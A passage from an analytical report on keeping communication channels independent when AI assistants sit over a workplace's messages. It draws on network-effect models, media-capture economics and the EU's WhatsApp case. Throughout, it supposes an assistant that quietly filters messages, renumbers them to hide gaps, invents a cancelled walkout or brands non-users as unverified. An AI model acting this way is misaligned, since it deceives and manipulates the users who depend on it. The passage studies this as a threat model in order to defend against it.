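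People usually do better than chance because some choices stand out. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people in Connecticut where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Tahrir Square seems to have been a similar meeting point in Cairo. Many of Gerbaudo's interviewees had lost touch with friends and relatives and found them only when they reached the square.

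### Agreeing on a place and time beforehand

A group that has already agreed where to go doesn't need to guess. Some Egyptian activists had posted meeting points on Facebook well before the shutdown. Ahmed Samih, who ran a human rights organisation in Cairo, told Gerbaudo that he had planned for losing both the internet and mobile phones. The activists had some warning, because the government blocked Facebook and Twitter for several hours on the first day of protest.

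Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, called for protests in Iran at eight in the evening on 8 and 9 January 2026. Crowds came out on the 8th, the night the authorities shut down the internet. People who already know when to protest can still turn up during a shutdown, though they may not hear if the plan changes.

The organiser of the walkout could propose at a staff meeting that if messages stop or contradict one another, everyone meets in the canteen at noon the next working day. Since all forty hear the rule together, each can expect the others to follow it. The rule would work well if the chat went down completely, but it could fail against a quiet filter, because the few people who noticed a problem would turn up to a nearly empty canteen.

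A regular meeting avoids this weakness because nobody has to notice a missing message first. If staff meet every Wednesday at noon whether or not anything seems wrong, colleagues who never saw the proposal for Thursday would hear about it a day ahead, and those whose assistant had told them Friday would learn the correct day. The meetings take an hour a week, and most of them will turn out to have been unnecessary.

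Staff can also make silence a warning. The organiser could promise a message at five o'clock every day, even when there is no news, and number the messages like the minutes. A missing or late message then counts as a failure. The assistant might renumber the messages to hide a gap, so the organiser should protect each number with a code agreed in person.

The drawback of any fixed meeting place is that the controller may know about it. An employer could lock the canteen or fill it with managers. Staff could instead agree to gather in smaller groups on each floor at the same time, which would make them harder to stop, as the scattered protests in Cairo were. But each group would need a way to tell the others how many had come, such as sending one person to each of the other floors.

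If the staff prefer a single meeting place, they should also agree on the order of their alternatives. Then everyone who finds the canteen locked will go to the car park, instead of some going there and others waiting at their desks for a message.

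## How convenience and network effects thin out other channels

A weekly canteen meeting works as a fallback only while people still attend it. The reply's last premise is that people's other channels will survive, but recent figures show people using several of them less.

### How much people still meet and phone

On an average day in 2025, 30% of Americans spent time socialising and communicating, down from 38% in 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). The average for the whole population fell from 41 minutes a day to 35. Dividing that average by the share who took part gives about 108 minutes per participant in 2015 and 117 in 2025. Americans therefore socialise on fewer days, though their get-togethers do not seem to be getting shorter, and news has fewer chances to spread by word of mouth.

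The survey records only a person's main activity, so a chat over lunch counts as eating and one at a desk counts as working. It may therefore miss most of the conversations in which staff would plan a walkout. It also has no data for six weeks in autumn 2025, when the US government shut down. On days they worked, 70% of employed people did at least some work at their workplace, so most could still talk to colleagues in person.

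The decline in socializing began before AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Pandey reports in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* that the average was 45 minutes a day twenty years ago, and that people aged 15 to 24 have gone from an hour a day to 35 minutes. Suggested causes include smartphones, remote work since the pandemic, more comfortable homes, food delivery and the closure of libraries, coffee shops and churches.

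Nightingale reports a Gallup poll with less gloomy results for young adults. Americans aged 18 to 34 estimated that they spent 11.2 hours a week with friends in 2025, barely less than the 11.4 hours in 2004. But the share of all adults who spent no time with friends in a typical week doubled to 16%. The 2025 estimate may also include some time online, because it combines a question about time with friends in person and one that did not specify how they spent it.

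*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup also surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, and their online friendships tended to add to these rather than replace them. Someone can check a suspicious message with a single close friend, but the walkout needs thirty people who can reach one another.

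Phone calls are declining faster. Ofcom's *Communications Market Report 2026* (2026) puts UK landline and mobile calls at 164 billion minutes in 2025, 7% less than the year before. Calls over online services such as WhatsApp had already overtaken them. Ofcom's *Telecommunications Market Data Update Q1 2026* (2026) shows that between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, landline minutes fell by 15%, mobile minutes by 5% and text messages by 21%.

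Letter volumes have been declining for longer. PostNord, the Danish postal company, delivered nearly 1.5 billion letters in 2000 and 110 million in 2024, according to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2025). The table converts these figures to yearly rates.

| Channel | Period | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Time socialising, US | 2015–2025 | −2% |
| Mobile call minutes, UK | 2024–2025 | −6% |
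| Letters, Denmark | 2000–2024 | −10% |
| Landline call minutes, UK | 2024–2025 | −19% |
| Text messages, UK | 2024–2025 | −23% |

A channel can remain available even as people use it less. UK mobile subscriptions still averaged 146 minutes of calls a month in 2025, about five minutes a day, and calling someone to verify an email takes only two minutes. The move to online services matters more than the drop in use, because a call in a messaging app is rarely independent of the messages.

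AI assistants could add to the decline by replacing small requests for help. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They paid half the participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day.

People who gave up AI for two weeks interacted with more people in person than the one-day group did, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt slightly less lonely. In daily reports, they did not spend significantly more time socialising on average, although the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. When Zhao and colleagues asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of the responses described little or no change. About 8% mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise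 have sought from AI.

These effects are small, and uneven dropout may have distorted them, since 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. But they suggest how a useful assistant could weaken an office's other channels without anyone intending it. An employee who asks the assistant how to claim overtime has one less reason to talk to the coworker at the next desk, who might have mentioned the walkout.

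### A model of a channel losing its users

A channel that depends on network effects can lose nearly all its users after a small change in how useful it is. Economists have modelled network effects since at least 1974, when Jeffrey Rohlfs published a theory of demand for communication services. A much simpler model than his is enough to show how a channel can lose its users this way.

Suppose each person must spend some money or effort to keep using a channel, such as paying for a subscription, walking to the canteen or checking a second inbox. This burden is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across people, so a tenth of them have a burden below 0.1, two tenths below 0.2, and so on. The channel is worth v × x to each user, where x is the share of people still using it and v is its value when everyone uses it. Once a year, everyone whose burden is greater than the channel's current value to them stops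 using it.

If v is 1.1, everyone stays, because the highest cost is below 1.1. If v is 0.9, the tenth of people with costs above 0.9 leave. With 90% of people still using the channel, it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so everyone with a cost above 0.81 leaves the next year. That lowers its value again, and use keeps falling towards zero.

If the channel is also worth 0.03 to each user regardless of how many others use it, use still falls but settles at 30%. At that point the channel is worth 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.03 = 0.3, which equals the highest cost among the people still using it.

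| Year | v = 1.1 | v = 0.9 | v = 0.9, plus 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 93% |
| 2 | 100% | 81% | 87% |
| 3 | 100% | 73% | 81% |
| 10 | 100% | 35% | 54% |
| 20 | 100% | 12% | 39% |
| Eventually | 100% | 0% | 30% |

Even a small value that does not depend on others has a large effect. Half of the users would stay if it were 0.05, and all of them would if it were 0.1.

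Convenience enters the model through v, which measures how much a channel adds to the others people have. An assistant that writes, sends and files messages makes calling less worth the trouble, even though phone calls are as good as before. If that lowers v for phone calls from 1.1, where everyone uses them, to 0.9, people eventually stop calling.

A channel that has reached zero is also hard to revive. Even if v returns to 1.1, the first person to come back finds nobody there and gains nothing. A channel that settled at 30% would start growing again as soon as v recovered. Keeping a few regular users can therefore make a channel much easier to revive, even when most people ignore it.

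Multi-homing, or using more than one service, helps if the second service is easy to keep. If nobody's cost is above 0.8, everyone stays even when v is 0.9. Keeping a colleague's number in a phone takes almost no effort, which helps explain why most people can still make a call long after they stop calling regularly.

The model overstates how readily close groups abandon a channel, because most people care whether their own contacts use it, not what share of the population does. Eight colleagues who only want to reach one another, and whose costs are all below 0.9, can keep a channel going after everyone else has left. Nobody has measured v for the channels in an office, so the model can't be used to predict how quickly any of them will decline.

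### Why letters collapse and meetings only thin out

Much of the value of meeting in person does not depend on how many other people do it. Two friends enjoy lunch together just as much if the rest of the town eats alone. People also share homes and workplaces for reasons that have nothing to do with communication. In the model, this means that the fixed part of the value is large and the part that depends on x is relatively small, so in-person contact should decline slowly and settle well above zero. A fall of about 2% a year is consistent with this, although the figures are not enough to predict where it will stop.

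A letter is useful only if the recipient checks the letterbox and a delivery network exists to carry it. Much of that network's cost stays the same when people send fewer letters. Suppose the fixed cost is 1 billion kroner a year. That is about 0.67 kroner per letter if people send 1.5 billion letters a year, but about 9 kroner if they send 110 million. The operator then has to raise prices or reduce the service, which gives more people a reason to stop sending letters.

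Letter volumes have fallen partly because individuals have lost interest in letters, but also because a few large senders, such as banks and government offices, can remove much of the post by themselves. Denmark made a digital mailbox for official letters compulsory for most people in 2014. According to Ofcom, 70% of UK letters in 2024 were bulk mail that other companies collected and Royal Mail delivered. The fall in total letters is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem of how friends or colleagues choose to reach one another.

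Meeting in person also depends partly on shared places. Pandey cites a 2025 report by researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder that found widespread closures of places where people spend time together. A canteen has fixed costs too, and an employer may close it if too few staff eat there. Staff could still talk in corridors, but the organiser would lose the only room where all forty colleagues can hear a plan together.

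### A platform that users would pay to leave together

People may keep using a channel even when they wish it did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this for TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 US college students.

The researchers first asked each user how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked again, telling users to assume that all the other participating students at their university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they measured how much each user would pay, or need to receive, to have all participating students, including themselves, deactivate their accounts.

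The answers had real consequences. For the first question, for example, the researchers planned to pick a payment at random and offer it only to students whose answers showed they would accept it. A student who exaggerated could therefore miss a payment they would have accepted.

| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
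| Payment they needed if others had a similar offer | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

On average, TikTok users valued being on the platform at $55 more than being the only one off it, but they valued a campus without TikTok at $24 more than the current situation. Being the only one off TikTok was therefore $79 worse for them than having no TikTok on campus. For Instagram, this difference was $53.

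Users disagree a good deal, which the averages don't show. Bursztyn and colleagues found that 60% of TikTok users, but only 46% of Instagram users, would be better off if everyone left. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that a simpler survey question reversed the ranking, with 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users saying they would prefer a world without the platform. The two questions may measure different things, since the first concerned a four-week break on one campus and the second a permanent end to the platform.

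The researchers said they would carry out the shared deactivation only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants put the chance of this for Instagram at about 45%. Students who thought it more likely were even keener for everyone to leave, so the uncertainty probably made the result look weaker than it was. By contrast, only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without navigation apps, which are useful whether or not friends have them.

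Among users who wanted everyone to leave a platform, the most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes research at UNSW Business School in Australia that reaches a similar conclusion. A platform can keep users without addicting them if leaving would make them worse off than staying.

A company can deliberately make leaving its product worse. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhones, which show messages from other phones in green bubbles. The colour makes it obvious who does not have an iPhone, and some teenagers are embarrassed to be without one. An assistant could do something similar by labelling messages from people who don't use it as unverified.

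An employee who gives up the office assistant while thirty-nine colleagues keep it has the same problem as a student who quits TikTok while their classmates stay on it. All forty employees might prefer to leave together, but they would have to agree on a date and a replacement, and the easiest way to arrange that is through the assistant. Interoperability would make it much easier for one employee to leave without the others.

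### Losing a channel that most people want to keep

The same problem can work in reverse, so that people abandon a channel most of them want to keep. In the model with v at 0.9, the channel is worth 0.9 to each user when everyone uses it. Although the 90% of people whose cost is below 0.9 would rather everyone used it than nobody did, it eventually loses all its users.

The decline starts when the 10% with the highest costs leave. Each gains an average of 0.05 by leaving, but their departure lowers the channel's value by 0.09 for each of the remaining 90%. In total, the people who stay lose about sixteen times as much as the people who leave gain, and those who leave have no reason to take that loss into account.

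A small payment at the start could prevent this. Paying the first people who would leave just enough to stay would cost 0.005 a year, averaged over the whole population, while the average person gains 0.4 a year from a channel that everyone uses. Ten years later, when use has fallen to 35%, bringing everyone back at once would cost about 0.235 per person, nearly fifty times as much. This assumes that people judge the channel by how many others use it now, without expecting those who left to return.

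Ofcom's figures on phone calls suggest that people can value a channel highly while using it less. In the UK, 92% of people consider phone calls essential or fairly important for keeping in touch with friends and family, though calling fell by 7% in a year. For post, the share is 62%. However, people may say a channel is important without being willing to pay to preserve it.

Staff with the longest commutes or the most urgent deadlines might be the first to stop coming to the office's weekly meeting. Each has a good reason to skip it and may assume that the others will keep it going. The organiser could offer them a lift or move the meeting to a better time, but this would work best before attendance had fallen far.

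### When the infrastructure closes

Someone who wants to keep using a letterbox or a landline depends on a company that may close the service. Denmark shows how quickly this can happen once the company has no legal duty to provide it. On 1 January 2024, the country ended the requirement that a state-designated operator deliver letters everywhere. PostNord delivered its last letter on 30 December 2025, according to *Denmark's postal reform* by the Universal Postal Union (the UN agency for postal services). Letter volumes had collapsed before the law changed, so the new law did not cause most of the decline.

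People in Denmark can still send letters because a private company, Dao, expanded its own service. RTTNews reports that customers have to take letters to a Dao outlet or pay extra for home collection, and that PostNord planned to remove about 1,500 red postboxes. Sending a letter this way takes more effort than dropping it into a postbox on the way to work.

The change also made delivery less reliable for a time. Dao's director told the Danish newspaper B.T. that the company had received about 15,000 enquiries about delays in January 2026 and almost none by July (*Dao*, 2026). The late post included bank cards, driving licences and letters to older people. But the problems may have continued, at least in the capital. B.T.'s *Københavns Kommune stopper brug af Dao til omdeling af breve* (2026) reports that Copenhagen's council ended its arrangement with Dao in August because of delivery problems.

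PostNord closed its telephone customer service around the time it stopped delivering letters. Hougaard (2026), in *Efter B.T.-artikler*, reports that the company promised to change its service in September after criticism in the press. Public complaints can therefore sometimes make a company reconsider closing a channel, especially when the people who lose it can complain together and a newspaper takes up the story.

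The UK is closing its old copper telephone network and moving landlines to broadband. Phone companies postponed the final switch-off from December 2025 to January 2027, partly because many older and disabled people wear emergency alarms that use the old lines. Ofcom counted 21.4 million landlines at the end of 2025, of which 12.9 million already used other technology, mainly broadband.

Most people will keep their landline when it moves to broadband, but it will become less independent of their other channels. The old network supplies its own electricity, so a simple corded phone works during a power cut. A broadband phone stops when the router loses power, unless the household has a backup battery. Mobile masts can also fail in a long power cut. The move therefore raises β, the share of failures with a common cause.

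Once the old network has closed, nobody can easily bring it back in an emergency. Staff who want a channel that works without mains electricity will have to meet in person or use paper or battery-powered radios.

### Sweden's protection of cash

Laws can keep a fallback available when few people use it every day, as US election rules did for paper ballots and Swedish law has done for cash. In surveys by Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, the share of people who had used cash for their most recent purchase fell from 39% in 2010 to about 10% by 2020. As use fell, banks closed cash counters and removed cash machines, which made cash harder to get for the people who still wanted it.

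Since 2021, Swedish law has required the largest banks to provide cash services across the country. No more than 0.3% of the population may live over 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw cash. The banks must also provide places where businesses can deposit cash. In the model, these requirements keep cash from becoming harder to use as other people stop using it.

The law did not require shops to accept cash, and many had stopped doing so. A person could live near a cash machine and still have few places to spend the cash. Swedish politicians have therefore debated whether sellers of essentials such as food and medicine should have to accept it. Such a rule would give cash a value that does not depend on how other customers pay, much like the 0.03 in the model.

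The Swedish government also sent every household a civil defence brochure in 2024 that advised keeping enough cash for about a week. Someone who follows this advice can buy food if card payments fail, even if they never use cash at other times. It is hard to tell how much the law has helped, because nobody knows how many cash machines the banks would have kept without it.

Payments resemble communication in several ways. Cash is useful only if other people accept it, and the system that distributes it has high fixed costs. In a crisis, cash also lets people avoid a company that controls electronic payments, just as a conversation lets staff avoid the assistant.

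But cash is easier to keep as a fallback than another way of reaching people. A banknote can sit in a drawer for years and still work, whereas phone numbers go out of date and people lose touch. A purchase needs only one buyer and one seller, while the walkout needs thirty people to use the same channel at about the same time. A customer also knows at once when a card has failed, but an employee may never learn that the assistant withheld a message.

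Cash also has a small number of large providers that the government can regulate. The same approach could work for phone networks, post and public records, although a law that keeps several services open does not keep them under separate ownership. Meeting in person has no provider to regulate. A law could require employers to give staff a room, but it could not make staff use it. A shared lunch hour might do more, because people would come to eat even when they had no plans to discuss.

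## Market concentration and the assistant that sits over every channel

Even if people keep using several channels, a merger can put those channels under one controller. The same can happen without a merger if people let a single assistant read and write in all their apps.

### What it costs to silence every outlet

Economists have studied a similar problem in the news media. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models how a government can keep a scandal out of the news without censorship, by paying each outlet to stay quiet. In the model, every outlet has proof of the scandal, and all voters learn about it if any outlet reports it.

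Suppose staying in office is worth $35 million to a politician, and an outlet that broke a damaging story alone would earn $10 million. Three outlets that all reported it would split the audience and earn about $3.3 million each, but each would still demand at least $10 million to stay quiet. The politician pays only if every outlet is going to accept, so each outlet knows that the other two will stay quiet and that it would have the story to itself if it refused. Silencing all three therefore costs $30 million. Silencing four would cost $40 million, which is more than the office is worth, so the politician would give up.

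In general, the politician can afford silence if

n × τ × a ≤ r

where n is the number of independent outlets, a is what one outlet would earn by reporting alone, and r is the value of staying in office. The last term, τ, is what the politician must spend to give an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit.

A merger can remove the protection without closing any outlets. If two owners buy the four outlets, the politician has to make only two payments, $20 million in total, and readers still see four titles.

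Besley and Prat expect τ to be low when an owner has other businesses that a government can favour. Until 2003 the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's top three newspapers, and it could gain from limits on imported Asian cars. Most companies that sell AI assistants also have other businesses and want things from governments, such as contracts and data centre permits.

The number of outlets can also be misleading. Suppose the outlets have a 50% chance of finding proof of a scandal, so that the story is worth $5 million on average. If starting an outlet costs $1 million, five can survive by honest reporting, which is too many for the politician to silence. If it costs $2 million, only two can survive by honest reporting. The politician can afford to silence up to three, and the model predicts that three will open in the hope of a bribe and that none will report the scandal.

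Data from 88 countries fit the theory loosely. Where the top five newspapers had more than 75% of the market, national leaders had been in office for an average of 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat warn against reading this as cause and effect, since a long-serving leader might also be the reason so few newspapers remain.

### The channel that Montesinos did not buy

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's secret police in the 1990s, bribed politicians, judges and the media on behalf of President Alberto Fujimori. He demanded receipts and filmed many of the meetings, which left unusually good evidence of how much it cost to buy silence. McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* to add up the bribes from 1998 to 2000.

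| Whom Montesinos bribed | Total per month | How many it took |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | under $300,000 | 17 of the 69 opposition members of Congress |
| Judges | about $250,000 (a guess from incomplete records) | a majority on a court, such as three of five Supreme Court judges |
| Television channels | over $3 million | every widely watched channel |

If one politician refused a bribe, Montesinos could try another, but a single television channel that refused could expose him to the whole country. Each channel could therefore demand a high price however many others he had already bought. Television owners were also richer than judges, but McMillan and Zoido doubt that this fully explains their higher price.

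Montesinos did not bribe Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000 an opposition politician released a video of Montesinos paying a congressman $15,000 a month to change sides, and Channel N showed it over and over. The bribed channels then broadcast it too, despite threats from Montesinos, and the government collapsed.

Channel N could not have informed a country of 28 million people on its own. McMillan and Zoido suggest that the larger channels covered the video because too many people had already heard about it for them to ignore it. In the office, a colleague who doesn't use the assistant could have a similar effect, but only if others repeated what that person said.

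The government could also use force instead of bribes. When Channel 2 began investigating Montesinos, the government took away the citizenship of its main owner, Baruch Ivcher, and with it his legal right to own a television channel. Ivcher later said that he had earlier refused a $19 million bribe. Force had its own drawbacks, since the seizure led to protests in Lima and a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives.

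### What to count when the controller is an AI

The media model suits a company or an official better than a misaligned AI, because an AI that already handles people's messages doesn't need to bribe anyone. If five companies build their assistants on the same AI model and that model is misaligned, five owners offer no more protection than one. Protection against a misaligned AI depends on how many separately trained models people rely on.

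Assistants from competing companies can already depend on the same underlying models. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's own models, including those behind a new version of Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models. Apple said it would keep running its AI features on its devices and its own servers, so Google would not gain access to what people ask Siri. But a flaw that arose when Google trained Gemini could affect both companies' assistants.

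Two of Besley and Prat's assumptions also fail for assistants. In their model, one honest outlet informs every voter, but an honest assistant informs one user, who still has to tell the others. The model also assumes that outlets can hide news but not invent it. Assistants can invent it, so four dishonest ones could tell staff that the walkout is off while a fifth correctly says it is on. Staff would need evidence they could judge for themselves, such as the organiser's original message, as Peruvians could with the video of the bribe.

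Besley and Prat extend their model to let outlets choose how much to spend on reporting. They find that only the best outlets receive bribes, because the rest seldom discover anything worth hiding. This result is less reassuring about small AI models. A small open-weight model on a laptop might likewise remain free of interference partly because it detects less.

### Tying an assistant to mail, messaging and devices

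A company can put its assistant between people by adding it to products they already use. Colville presents a count of the products that feed each company's assistant. The count comes from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Google's assistant draws on 29 products, including Android, Chrome, Gmail, Meet and Contacts. Microsoft's Copilot draws on 18, including Windows, Outlook, Teams and LinkedIn.

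This kind of bundling is called tying. Workplaces that use Microsoft's software already had mail, chat and calls from one company before Copilot existed. Tying adds an intermediary that can summarise and write in all three, and makes a rival's assistant less useful by comparison. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect companies to design their services to work best with their own agents.

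The auction site eBay already stops people from moving to another channel. It detects and forbids attempts by users to exchange contact details through its messages, since buyers and sellers who can reach each other directly might stop paying its fees. An assistant with a similar rule could remove an organiser's phone number from an email.

### One assistant across rival companies' apps

An assistant on the device can bring together channels owned by different companies. Kapoor and colleagues expect today's narrow agents, such as one for email and another for shopping, to merge into a single digital concierge that can use any app for its owner.

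If the organiser sends the same proposal by email, text, WhatsApp and Signal, a colleague who reads only the phone assistant's summary cannot check one copy against another, because the same AI summarises all four.

End-to-end encryption does not protect messages from an assistant that has permission to view the screen or read notifications. An assistant that can type into the app can also send replies. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, warned in 2025 that agents would need this kind of access to do what their makers promise. That May, Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, after Microsoft introduced Recall, which regularly takes screenshots so that users can search what they have seen.

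The colleague can still open each app and read the original messages. An assistant that only summarises cannot change what Signal displays, so anyone who reads the originals there can check the summary. But if the company that makes the operating system is dishonest, what the screen shows is unreliable too.

Whoever controls a device assistant can interfere with a group without having a monopoly. Suppose a random subset of the forty colleagues uses one company's assistant, and the organiser does not. The controller can read the plan if at least one colleague uses the assistant, and can stop the walkout by hiding the plan from eleven people, because the other twenty-nine are too few. The table assumes that everyone the controller cannot reach would join the walkout.

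| Share of people who use the assistant | Chance that it can read the plan | Chance that it can stop the walkout |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 70% | almost none |
| 10% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 20% | almost certain | 16% |
| 30% | almost certain | 69% |
| 40% | almost certain | 96% |

Competition therefore protects delivery much better than it protects secrecy. If five companies each had 20% of the market, all five could almost certainly read the plan, but each would have only a 16% chance of being able to stop it. If two companies had 40% each, either could probably stop it alone. An organiser who gives up an assistant for privacy gains little unless all forty colleagues do the same.

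National market shares can also hide concentration inside a workplace. An employer usually chooses one assistant for everyone, so that assistant's share on work devices is close to 100% even if few people use it elsewhere.

### The dispute over AI assistants on WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller AI assistants inside WhatsApp, which Meta owns. The assistants connected through an interface that Meta offers to businesses, such as travel agents, for chatting with customers. Meta also pre-installed its own assistant, Meta AI, in the app. Italy's competition authority opened a case over this in July 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*.

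On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar rival general-purpose assistants from the interface, effective 15 January 2026. Italy's authority widened its case and ordered interim measures, which apply while an investigation continues. A Spanish company, the French start-up Agentik and the maker of the assistant Poke complained to the European Commission, as The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports.

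The Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that the Commission told Meta on 9 February 2026 that it might impose interim measures, that Meta let rivals back in for a fee on 4 March, and that the Commission replied on 15 April that the fee was in effect equivalent to the ban. Meta then offered one month of free access in May, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

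On 9 June, the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access to WhatsApp on the terms that had applied before October (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It had found that WhatsApp appeared to be dominant in consumer messaging, that Meta appeared to be abusing this position, and that the harm might become irreparable before the investigation ended. It had not yet decided whether Meta had broken the law.

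Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said that without the order the market could have "tipped", meaning one company would have gained a lead that rivals could not reverse. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) gives June 2029 as the order's final limit and 2019 as the date of the last such order. Meta said it would appeal. In a statement quoted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), it objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free while European businesses kept paying for it.

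*ChatGPT WhatsApp'a Geri Döndü* (Hasırcıoğlu, 2026) reports that by mid-July people in the European Economic Area could use ChatGPT on WhatsApp again, for free. In its full decision, published later, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored meaningful access (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

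The ban and the fee kept free rival assistants off WhatsApp for most of five months. That is quick for a competition case but very slow for people organizing a walkout. Users could still open ChatGPT's own app or website, so they lost only a convenient way to get a second opinion. The order also covers only assistants that people choose to message, so it does not change who carries or reads messages between two colleagues.

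### Where the market for assistants is heading

The history of internet search supports the case for expecting concentration. Trying another search engine is free and takes seconds, yet Google's share is close to 90%, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Defaults are part of the reason. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, and in 2024 a US court ruled that Google had used such deals to illegally maintain its monopoly.

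Users may find it harder to leave an assistant than a search engine, because the assistant stores their personal history. An agent that has spent years learning whom its user trusts, how they write and which meetings they skip will do better work than a new one. Kapoor and colleagues note that ChatGPT could already refer to all of a user's past conversations in 2025, and that Gemini could draw on a user's search history.

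Part of the evidence on the other side is how quickly shares have moved. Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, put ChatGPT's share of visits to the main AI chatbot sites at about 87% in January 2025 and about 65% a year later. Gemini's share rose from about 6% to about 22%. A standard measure of concentration divides 1 by the sum of the squared shares. By that measure, the market went from the equivalent of 1.3 equal competitors to 2.1.

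These figures suggest that people will change assistants, but the company that gained the most had an operating system, a browser and a search engine through which to promote its own assistant. The figures also leave out mobile apps and assistants built into other products, and they predate the personal agents that six large companies released starting in mid-2026. Early usage numbers for those agents are small. In October, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse. That is under 3% of the two countries' population, about the same share as in the first row of the table on reading and stopping the walkout.

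Falling prices make it easier for newcomers to offer a capable assistant. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Open-weight models also help, since a start-up can build on one without a rival's permission. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that the supply of good open models depends on a few companies continuing to publish them, and that licences may forbid uses that threaten the publisher's main business.

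Cheap models don't help a newcomer that cannot reach people's messages. In Besley and Prat's terms, the cost of entry includes the cost of getting access to the mail, contacts and apps that make an agent useful. Meta's fee shows that a platform can raise that cost while the price of the AI is falling.

Using several assistants at once (multi-homing) is easy with chatbots, because a user can put the same question to two of them. It is harder with agents, because two agents answering the same email will send two replies, and each needs its own access to the user's accounts. People may therefore keep several chatbots for questions but let one agent handle their messages. They could then still get a second opinion on a legal question, but they would have no second assistant to check what the agent says a colleague wrote.

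On this evidence, a few large companies seem more likely to share the market over the next few years than one company is to dominate it, with each strongest among people who already use its products. The market would still be concentrated enough to matter, because an assistant with a 30 or 40% share could stop the walkout.

### What each remedy would keep independent

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms, requires WhatsApp and Messenger to let their users exchange messages with users of any smaller service that requests it. WhatsApp opened to two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025. Signal and Threema declined to connect because of privacy concerns.

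Interoperability lets people choose an app independently of their contacts, which removes much of the penalty that Bursztyn and colleagues measured on TikTok for leaving while others stay. But every message to people who stay on WhatsApp still arrives there. Interoperability could also leave fewer people with a second app ready when the first fails. Someone who now keeps both WhatsApp and Signal has two separately run channels, and might delete one if the two services connected.

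The same law requires the makers of large operating systems to give rival services access to features that their own services use. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how this applies to the Android features that Gemini relies on. Such access lets people choose which assistant reads across their apps, but it does not reduce how much that assistant can read.

Rules on moving personal data address the lock-in that stored history creates. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to explore applying them to agents from the start, so that users can leave a provider whenever they like. The threat of leaving gives a company a reason to behave well, but only if users can tell when it behaves badly, and quiet filtering would be hard to notice. Original messages and contacts are safe to take to a new assistant, but the old assistant's notes may contain its mistakes. If those notes wrongly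 describe the organiser as unreliable, the new assistant could treat this as a fact.

Kapoor and colleagues put most of their hope in "agent advocates", agents that users control and that act only for them. The paper contrasts a representative, such as a lawyer, with a go-between that serves both sides and takes something for itself. An advocate would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could create a group chat for people on different messaging services without waiting for the companies to connect them, and it could do some of the organising work that now discourages users from acting together.

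In the walkout example, this would give the forty assistants forty separate controllers instead of one. An employer or a technology company would then have to interfere with many devices individually. The change would protect less against a misaligned AI if the assistants were all built on the same open-weight model, because they could share a flaw.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably loyal to its user, and that a company could begin with loyal agents and change course for profit. They also accept that earlier attempts to decentralise digital services often failed, and that models good enough for the job may not run on personal devices for some time. They therefore propose publicly funded models and computing power, credentials that identify who is responsible for each agent, and clearinghouses that would check dealings between agents for fraud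 and collusion. They do not expect clearinghouses to become the new platforms, because each would perform one narrow task. However, a clearinghouse that handled most agents' messages could still learn a great deal about who was organising what.

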